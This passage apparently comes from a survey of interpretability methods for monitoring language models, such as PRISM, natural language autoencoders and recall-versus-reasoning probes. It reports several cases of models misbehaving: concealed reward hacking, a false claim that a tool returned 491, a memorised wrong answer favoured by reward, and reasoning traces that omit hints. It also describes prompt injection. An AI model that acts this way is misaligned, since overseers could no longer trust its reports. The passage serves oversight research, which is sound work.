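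An oracle might do well on some tasks just by reconstructing the text that the target model has read. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, then gave them only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% for a model with no oracle training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles recovered some information not in the prompt, but they missed most of it. The target models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the biographies correctly when asked directly.

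Karvonen and colleagues also report that their oracles often guess wrong, because their training does not teach them to express uncertainty. The question itself can suggest a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles, simple wording changes shifted the scores by about 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but unrelated answer about users choosing a certain phrase because it is memorable.

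### The Jacobian lens

Another approach is to do without a second model. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, either next or later in the text. It is the method labelled "J-lens" in Gupta and Tembey's comparison. The calculation is

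lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where J is a matrix that estimates how a small change in an activation at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, for the same token and later ones. Gurnee and colleagues average this effect over 1,000 prompts, so that J reflects what an activation usually leads to and not what it leads to in one context. The rest of the formula is the model's own final step for scoring tokens.

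For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. According to the review, the lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and will probably miss some concepts and produce some false positives.

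The basic lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token. For the email request, it can't show an instruction not to reveal the party, because that takes a sentence to express. It might list "boss", "party" and "secret", but a reader would have to guess how they fit together.

### How PRISM produces a list of instructions

Gressel and colleagues designed PRISM to write out all the instructions in a prompt as a bulleted list, using only activations. They score a list on two measures:

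coverage = instructions that the list recovers / instructions in the prompt

hallucination rate = items in the list with no support / items in the list

Take the email request, with its four instructions, and suppose the monitor reports:

- write an email to the user's boss
- keep the tone polite
- do not reveal the surprise party
- stay under 100 words

The first three items match instructions in the prompt, but no item matches the instruction about the meeting date, so coverage is 3/4, or 0.75. The fourth item is wrong because the user set no word limit, so the hallucination rate is 1/4, or 0.25. A monitor that reported only "write a polite email to the boss" would have a hallucination rate of zero, but its coverage would be 0.5 and it would miss the secret. A vague summary leaves little room for mistakes, so the hallucination rate has to be read together with coverage.

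PRISM reads activations from the last 128 tokens of the model's response. In the main experiments, these came from layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B, which gives a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. A learned linear map converts each list into the form in which the model normally receives a token. A copy of Qwen3.5-9B with a small set of added weights then reads the converted activations and writes the list of instructions. It receives no question and none of the original text. The copy shares most of its weights with the target model, so running PRISM does not require loading a second full model.

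PRISM's training has two stages. In the first, Qwen3.5-9B listed the instructions in each of about 280,000 prompts. A human check of 180 items from these lists found 176 correct. PRISM learns to predict each list token by token from the activations. This teaches it the format, but it also penalises correct instructions that are worded differently, and it doesn't distinguish missing instructions from invented ones.

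The second stage addresses this with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. PRISM writes six lists for the same activations, and another language model, Gemma-4-31B, judges each item. The reward is

r = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination rate − length penalty

Training then favours the lists that scored above their group's average. The length penalty is 0.15 for each item over 1.5 times the number of instructions or short of half that number. With four instructions, a list of two to six items has no penalty. The four-item list above scores 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65, and the one-line summary scores 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. Gressel and colleagues gave coverage more weight because a reviewer can see an invented item in the list but cannot notice a missing one.

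### What PRISM recovers

The test set has 1,000 prompts in four equal groups. The first group contains simple requests, and the second contains prompts that set constraints on role, style or format. In the third, the developer's instructions give the model a hidden goal, such as steering the user towards a product. In the fourth, a document, email or tool result contains an inserted instruction. PRISM's training data included no hidden goals or inserted instructions. The closest competitor in every group was an activation oracle that Gressel and colleagues trained for the same target model.

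| Test prompts | Reward, activation oracle | Reward, PRISM after stage one | Reward, PRISM | Coverage, PRISM | Hallucination rate, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 0.892 | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.002 |
| Constraints | 0.396 | 0.617 | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.022 |
| Hidden goals | 0.417 | 0.563 | 0.641 | 0.646 | 0.008 |
| Inserted instructions | 0.423 | 0.468 | 0.658 | 0.685 | 0.048 |
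| Average | 0.532 | 0.653 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.020 |

Most of PRISM's advantage came from prompts with several instructions. On simple requests, the oracle did nearly as well. Reinforcement learning helped most with inserted instructions, where PRISM has to report both the user's task and the attacker's.

A monitor can achieve high coverage by recovering the harmless instructions while missing the attack, so Gressel and colleagues scored the adversarial items separately. PRISM recovered 84.4% of the hidden goals and 67.6% of the inserted instructions, compared with 43.6% and 46.0% for the oracle. On nearly 25,000 examples from three public collections of attacks, its overall coverage was 0.772, close to its average on the main test. Its coverage was lower with other target models, at 0.709 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.617 for Ministral-3-8B.

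The hallucination rate needs more caution because the judge's rules are lenient. If the user asked for an email of under 200 words, the judge would not count a report of "stay under 100 words" as a hallucination, because the prompt does contain a word limit. The wrong number would only reduce coverage. The judge also counts an item as supported if it describes something visible in the response, even if no instruction asked for it. When GPT-5.5 rescored the same lists, PRISM's hallucination rate rose from 0.020 to 0.051 and its coverage fell from 0.767 to 0.735. PRISM's coverage was still much higher than the oracle's, which was 0.503.

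A more basic limitation is that the answer key comes from the prompt, so it lists the instructions the model received but doesn't show which of them affected the response. For the main test, Gressel and colleagues chose attacks that the model had followed, so the recovered instruction probably did matter. But they also ran PRISM on two sets of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-9B almost always refused, complying with none of 1,500 in one set and 9 of 300 in the other. PRISM recovered 61.5% and 87.1% of the adversarial instructions from activations recorded mostly while the model was refusing them. An instruction in PRISM's list may therefore be one that the model rejected, and TaskTracker's alarms are ambiguous in the same way.

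Gressel and colleagues also tested where the recovered information comes from. They kept the model's response fixed and recomputed its activations while preventing the response tokens from attending to the prompt. Average coverage fell from 0.767 to 0.538. Coverage of simple requests fell only slightly, from 0.977 to 0.930, because an answer usually makes a simple request obvious. Coverage of hidden goals fell by about half, from 0.646 to 0.328. PRISM seems to combine what it can infer from the response with what the activations carry over from the prompt. The test gives only an approximate measure of each source's contribution, since PRISM had never been trained on activations computed without attention to the prompt.

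### Natural language autoencoders

PRISM can only learn to report things for which researchers can supply correct answers, and nobody can supply them for everything a model computes. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, use reconstruction instead. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words. A second model, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to recreate the activation. If the recreated activation is close to the original, the description must have contained a good deal of information about the original.

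Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a single activation from a middle or late layer in place of one token in its prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an added constant converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this conversion is needed because the reconstructor's activation reflects the state of a model that has just read a description.

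Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one:

L = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

V(h) is the verbaliser's description of activation h, and R turns it back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert the loss into the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / average of |h − h̄|²

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. Suppose that activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from h̄, and that the reconstructions lie at an average squared distance of 0.24 from the originals. The fraction of variance explained is then 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score zero, and a perfect one would score 1.

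An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and summarise what a model would need to keep track of at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. The two models were then trained together without summaries, with the verbaliser rewarded for descriptions that led to good reconstructions, and the variance explained rose to between 60% and 80%.

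The loss does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their reconstruction scores went up. The summaries, together with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, kept the descriptions in ordinary English. To check whether the wording still concealed a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

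### How accurate are the descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five evaluations in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. These included classifying texts and detecting whether an assistant had held back its best answer for safety reasons. The descriptions also revealed traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the context implied. Performance improved during training for all three target models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some gains were small. On classification, the verbaliser for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. It did best on four of the five evaluations even though its fraction of variance explained was the lowest of the three, so that fraction is a poor way to compare descriptions of different models. A language model that could read the full text would probably do well on all five. The evaluations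 therefore show that the descriptions became more informative with training, but not whether they are better than other methods.

In one investigation, such descriptions helped researchers who didn't know what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while the responses had stayed in the original language, and they later found such data.

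In a more controlled test, AI agents had to find out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model had been trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the descriptions found the underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the model's training data. Agents with other tools for examining the model succeeded less than 3% of the time.

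The descriptions also contain confabulations, fluent statements that nothing in the activation or the context supports. For a couplet about a carrot, one description referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions of ordinary text and compare them with the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, though most of the false ones were at least related to the text. Claims about the theme were more reliable than claims about names, quotations and other details. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records correctly gave the subject but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

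The researchers produced descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions for earlier tokens. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

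All these checks concern statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Statements about what the model is planning or suspects can't be compared this way, so the checks can't show how often those statements are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for support from other methods when they studied cases such as a model that disregarded a faulty calculator or one that suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

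### Does a good reconstruction make a description true?

Several later papers question the method's central assumption. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it. A library shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without summarising its contents. The paper cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

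*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes a stronger case, using an artificial setting in which the researchers knew what was true. Verbalisers and reconstructors that were trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. The gap between the share of claims that the reconstruction relied on and the share that were true ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. This doesn't show that Anthropic's verbalisers do the same, and the paraphrasing tests are some evidence that they don't. But a code that uses false statements may survive paraphrasing. If "the text mentions a king" signalled something unrelated, the French translation would carry the signal just as well.

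Findings also differ on whether more training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also kept adding unsupported details. It proposes Flow-NLA, which estimates the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of reconstructing a single one. Two descriptions can lead to the same best guess and earn the same reconstruction reward while fitting different ranges. Estimating the range distinguishes them, which gives the verbaliser a more informative training signal. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in confabulation.

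### Editing a description to change the output

A reconstructor can turn an edited description into a change in the model's activations, which makes it possible to test more than accuracy. Adding a chosen direction to activations in this way is called steering. If the model's behaviour then changes as predicted, the description has probably captured something the model uses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then took the difference, Δ = R(edited) − R(original), and added it to the activation at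 the line break:

h → h + α · |h| · Δ/|Δ|

When α, which sets the strength of the intervention, was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. One new line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd or incomplete. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

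The result may have a simpler explanation, because the edited description contained the word "mouse" and the added direction might just make the model more likely to say that word, whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the developer's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and added the resulting direction at that token only. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction had less effect.

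Here, editing the part of the description about the reward changed the kind of number the model chose. That makes the result harder to explain as a boost to particular words. The example is still small and fragile. Minor changes to the prompt altered how often Opus 4.6 chose an even number, and the original behaviour did not appear when the researchers ran the prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

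## Can a monitor tell recall of a fact from working out an answer?

Editing "reward" to "penalty" changed which numbers Claude Opus 4.6 chose. The same kind of experiment can show whether a model recalled that 91 is not prime or worked it out. The difference matters because a recalled answer can become wrong if a detail of the question changes.

### Two routes to an answer

A model takes the recall route when its weights link the question directly to the answer. It takes the working-out route when it first computes an intermediate result and the answer depends on that result:

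recall: question → answer

working out: question → intermediate result → answer

A researcher can test for this definition by replacing the intermediate result, which a recalled answer doesn't have, with a different one. If the model worked out its answer, the answer should change to match. For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed a model's count of legs from 8 to 6.

A model may work out the answer to a question that seems to need only recall, or recall the answer to one that seems to need working out. The sum 6 + 9 is arithmetic, but a model that has seen it thousands of times may have memorised the answer, 15. The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is about facts, but a model works out the answer if it first recalls that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. If it has instead memorised a whole sentence from its training data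 that gives the answer, the same reply counts as recall.

A familiar puzzle with one detail changed is harder to classify. In the original, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the ball costs 5 cents. If the total is $1.30, the ball costs 15 cents. A model that still answers 5 cents has recalled the old answer, while one that answers 15 cents has probably recalled the method and applied it to the new numbers. The original puzzle can't be used to tell recall from calculation, because both give 5 cents.

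A model can also use recall and reasoning in parallel within one answer. Most studies avoid these complications by labelling the type of question rather than how the model answers it, so mathematics problems count as reasoning and trivia questions as recall. Probes trained on such labels learn to recognise types of question, regardless of how the model answers them.

### Tracing one answer at a time

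In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked directly for intermediate results in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, using a method called circuit tracing. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained an easier-to-interpret substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. The substitute has 30 million features, each active on only a few inputs and often matching a recognisable concept, such as Texas. It takes its attention patterns from the original model, and an error term corrects for what the features miss.

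The method produces an attribution graph for each prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. The researchers remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand. The graph describes the substitute model, so they check its predictions by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

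Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the intermediate result. They took the features for California from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model worked out the answer. But they also found a shortcut running alongside the two steps, so a monitor that had to choose between "recall" and "working out" would leave out part of what happened.

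Addition also combined recall and calculation. For 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another looked up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The model had memorised the single-digit addition table but used it as one step in a longer calculation.

The lookup features were also active in text that contained no written sum. One of them, the feature for 6 + 9, helped to predict that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 came out in a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, a result that a memorised list of particular sums could not produce.

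When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph did not show this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again within that conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. A text monitor that relied on this explanation would correctly identify the answer as worked out but misidentify the method.

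Circuit tracing is too slow and unreliable to serve as a monitor. It gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

### The faulty calculator

Anthropic used the method on a more puzzling answer when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict and, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), claimed that the tool had produced this answer. The developer had told the model that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but had also told it to report results accurately.

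The transcript shows that the report was false, but not why. The model could have miscopied the number, corrected it without saying so, or tried to mislead the user. An initial analysis found active features related to bugs and deception, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had intended to deceive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoder to the transcript. Its descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and returned to that result when it wrote the answer, instead of using the tool's output. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned it. The same idea recurred in the descriptions of several tokens, which made confabulation less likely but did not rule it out.

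An attribution graph supported this account without relying on a verbaliser. Features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem, before the model had called the tool, and features for "ends in 92" were active on the tool's result. Both influenced the final answer, but the model attended more strongly to its earlier calculation. The graph appeared in the system card, three months before the descriptions were published, and was the first evidence pointing away from deliberate deception. A further test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and see whether the model then reports 492.

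Once the model had written 491, features for false information became active, and a verbaliser described the reply as deceptive. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, it produced lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?". Anthropic concludes that the model first used its earlier calculation and then recognised the answer as misleading. A deception probe might well have correctly flagged the false report, but a reviewer could easily have misjudged why the model gave it.

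The case also shows that a model can use both calculation and recall to give one answer. The model worked out 491 many tokens before it wrote the number, then retrieved the result when it answered. A monitor that read only the activations at the answer could miss the calculation.

In another case from the system card, Opus 4.6 gave a memorised answer instead of the one it calculated. Training had rewarded it for giving 48 as the area of a triangle whose area was really 24. In its reasoning it repeatedly calculated 24 but kept writing 48, which it gave as its final answer. An attribution graph traced this to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the problem. A verbaliser's description of a token in the problem called 48 the standard answer. The written reasoning showed the conflict, and the activations helped to show that 48 came from memory.

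### Are there separate parts for recall and reasoning?

If recall and reasoning used different parts of a model, a monitor could watch those parts without tracing each answer. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for such parts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, using 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions were linguistics olympiad puzzles, in which the solver works out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. Others were short questions built from the same facts as the recall questions.

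The researchers took measurements at the last token of each prompt, including the size of the activations, how widely each attention head spread its attention, and which neurons in the feed-forward networks fired. About 74% of the attention heads differed between the two kinds of question, with 239 favouring recall and 219 favouring reasoning. Roughly a third of the neurons also differed strongly. They then disabled the parts they had identified and measured the change in accuracy.

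| Parts disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts, same number | −2% | −2% |

Each intervention mostly affected the ability it targeted, which would be unexpected if the link were only a correlation. But with 30 questions of each kind, a drop of 15 percentage points is only four or five answers.

The evidence that recall and reasoning happen in different layers is weaker. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers handle recall and deep layers handle reasoning. But in their consistency check, only layers 1, 2 and 18 reliably favoured reasoning, and the 15 layers that favoured recall included 17, 19 and 25. Their abstract also mentions the Llama and Mistral families, but the paper describes experiments only on the Qwen model and lists the other two as future work.

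Fartale and colleagues say they matched the two sets of questions for length and difficulty, but their own example makes this hard to accept. The recall question, "What is the capital of France?", has six words. The matching reasoning question has 17. It asks which continent Paris is in and supplies the facts needed to answer, namely that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe. A model could also ignore those facts and recall that Paris is in Europe, in which case the "reasoning" question would test recall.

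Even a large difference between groups may be of little use for a single answer. Fartale and colleagues counted a neuron as specialised only if its effect size was above 1:

d = (average for recall − average for reasoning) / standard deviation

Suppose a neuron's values follow a bell curve for each kind of question, with the same spread, and d is 1. The AUROC is then about 0.76, so the values are in the wrong order in nearly a quarter of pairs with one question of each kind. A threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies about 31% of questions. A study with enough questions would still find the difference highly significant, but a monitor would have to combine many such signals.

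### A direction for reasoning and memorisation

A direction in the residual stream does combine them, because it draws on every number in an activation. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one with a simple subtraction:

r = average h over reasoning questions − average h over memory questions

Here h is the activation at the last token of the question, and each layer has its own r. Projecting a new activation onto r gives a score, which should be high for questions that need reasoning and low for questions that need memory.

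The researchers studied Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems from GSM8K and its multilingual version to test reasoning, and Chinese humanities questions and factual questions from PopQA to test memory. To split MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-4o scored each question from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning).

The same direction separated the two groups across subjects, formats and languages, so it probably didn't depend on a few particular English words. On MMLU-Pro, the direction's scores also rose with GPT-4o's (rank correlation 0.84 for Llama 3 and 0.75 for Mistral). Programming tasks fell near the boundary. Hong and colleagues attribute this to programming needing both memory and reasoning, but a task could also fall there because it resembles neither group.

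To test whether the models use the direction, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations for reasoning questions and subtracted a multiple for memory questions. They had first tuned the size of the multiple on separate data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the change.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
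| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

Steering in the expected direction helped in all these cases, so the direction has some effect on how well the models answer. But most of the large gains came from MMLU-Pro, and the gains on PopQA and GSM8K were small, so steering may also have changed how the models handled MMLU-Pro in particular.

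Another experiment comes closer to distinguishing recall from working out an answer. GSM-Symbolic takes 100 problems from GSM8K and generates 50 versions of each, with different numbers and other details. When Hong and colleagues pushed activations away from the reasoning direction, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems. A moderate push slightly improved accuracy on the originals. They suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could answer some of it from memory. If so, the direction is more closely connected with working out answers than with mathematics as a subject.

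Hong and colleagues also examined 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the opposite side from GPT-4o's label. Moving the activations to the labelled side raised accuracy from zero to 21%. Since accuracy started at zero, it could only rise, and some of the improvement may have come from changing the activations at all, regardless of direction. The experiment also leaves the monitoring problem unsolved, because the researchers chose the direction using GPT-4o's label for the question, which doesn't show which route the model would have taken without the change.

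### How much do length and wording explain?

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested how easily a monitor could separate recall questions from reasoning questions without reading activations. In a first comparison between mathematics problems and PopQA, prompt length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.994. A probe that had learned only to measure prompt length would therefore have seemed almost perfect at telling recall from reasoning.

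Nabi then built a fairer set of 400 questions, half from two collections of mathematics problems, including GSM8K, and half from PopQA and another trivia collection. The two halves had similar distributions of question length. Length alone now gave an AUROC of 0.66, but a classifier that used only the words in the question still reached 0.991. A single direction in the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, calculated by Hong and colleagues' method, reached 1.00.

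The activations can therefore add almost nothing on this set. The scores at different layers support this, since the direction already had an AUROC of about 0.992 in the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing. In TaskTracker's hardest check, by contrast, the signal appeared only in later layers. Nabi accordingly describes the direction as separating groups of tasks, not as a reasoning mechanism. Matching the questions for length also doesn't match them for difficulty.

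Training can also change the direction. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A new direction calculated for the trained model again reached 1.00, but the average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45, which is an angle of about 63 degrees. A developer who updates a model can't assume that the old direction will still work.

### Movement in the activations

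The studies so far take a snapshot at the end of the question. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, by Furuya and Tanimura (2026), instead follows the activations while a model writes its reasoning and answer. For each token t and layer ℓ, it measures two distances:

m(t, ℓ) = |h(t, ℓ) − h(t−1, ℓ)|

c(t, ℓ) = |h(t, ℓ) − h(t, ℓ−1)|

Here m is the movement from one token to the next at the same layer, and c is the change from one layer to the next at the same token. A softmax over the layers turns c into weights. The score for a token is the weighted sum of m over the layers, and the score for the response is the average over its tokens. The calculation needs no labels or training. For example, if a model has two layers with c equal to 1 and 3, the weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. If m is 2 at the first layer and 5 at the second, the token scores 0.12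 × 2 + 0.88 × 5 = 4.64.

Furuya and Tanimura compared the score for correct and incorrect answers. In five reasoning models, correct answers usually had more movement. The gap was widest in mathematics and science, and smaller in subjects such as history and law that depend more on knowledge. They interpret this as a sign of internal reasoning. But the comparison doesn't test whether the score can tell a recalled answer from a worked-out one, because a model can recall a right answer or reason its way to a wrong one.

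Counting tokens worked about as well even for predicting correctness, and shorter responses were more likely to be right. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five reasoning models.

| Test | Movement score | Token count |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The movement score carries some information beyond the length of an answer. Furuya and Tanimura grouped one model's (Qwen3-4B's) answers to MATH-500 by length, and the score still helped to predict which answers within a group were correct.

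Their interventions give more direct evidence about reasoning. The score rose when they switched on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, in which the model writes a long reasoning trace. That result is hard to interpret because thinking mode changes several things at once. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that experiments should separate the written trace, the path of the activations and the amount of computation. When Furuya and Tanimura instead put part or all of another model's reasoning in the prompt, the score fell for both correct and incorrect answers, as expected if the model had less left to work out.

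Their last experiment uses the same questions throughout, which avoids the differences in wording, length and difficulty between recall and reasoning questions. They trained Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to a set of mathematics problems and tested it on those problems as training went on. Accuracy improved slightly while the movement score fell steadily. Responses also got shorter, but more gradually. One would expect this if the model was relying more on memory, although training may have changed the activations in other ways. The figures are averages over all the problems, so they do not show whether the score could identify which individual answers the model had memorised.

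## Does the written reasoning show when the model has made up its mind?

A model that has memorised an answer may still write several paragraphs of reasoning before giving it. A reader would probably assume that the model was undecided until near the end. If the model decided earlier, a monitor that reads only the text can miss when it did. Researchers first tested a related assumption, that the written reasoning mentions whatever influenced the answer.

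### Hints that the trace leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably influenced it, and complete written reasoning would have included it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

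Both models are now outdated, but OpenAI still uses the same kind of test on its current ones. The result shows that a trace can leave out a cause of the answer. Chen and colleagues compared only finished responses, so finding out when the model settled on its answer requires readings from partway through the trace.

### Three readings of an unfinished trace

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, took such readings from two open models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux has 5,280 usable questions in 57 subjects, and most questions mainly require recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer.

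The researchers let each model write its full trace and answer. They then went back to many points in the trace and used what was available at each point to try to predict which option the model would finally choose, whether or not that option was correct.

One prediction came from an attention probe, which reads the activations at one layer for all the tokens so far. Another came from forced answering, in which the researchers cut off the trace, added an end-of-reasoning marker and the opening of an answer, and compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D. Unlike the probe, a forced answer can use every layer of the model. It also puts the model in an unusual situation, since the model would not normally have stopped there.

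The last prediction came from a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw the question, the options and the trace up to that point. It could name an option or reply "N/A" if the text did not yet point to one. Its instructions were not to solve the question itself, and not to treat the mere discussion of an option as a sign that the model favoured it.

### Why the probe has to read many tokens

A linear probe on single tokens almost completely failed at this task. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, it predicted the final answer 31.9% of the time, averaged over positions in the trace, compared with about 28% for guessing. The attention probe reached 88.0% at the same layer. Boppana and colleagues think this is because the model updates its answer at particular tokens and does not keep a copy at every token. For example, the activation for a word in the middle of a sentence about the French Revolution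 may hold little information about option B.

In its simplest form, an attention probe has a list of numbers q that gives each token t a weight, and a list w for each answer option:

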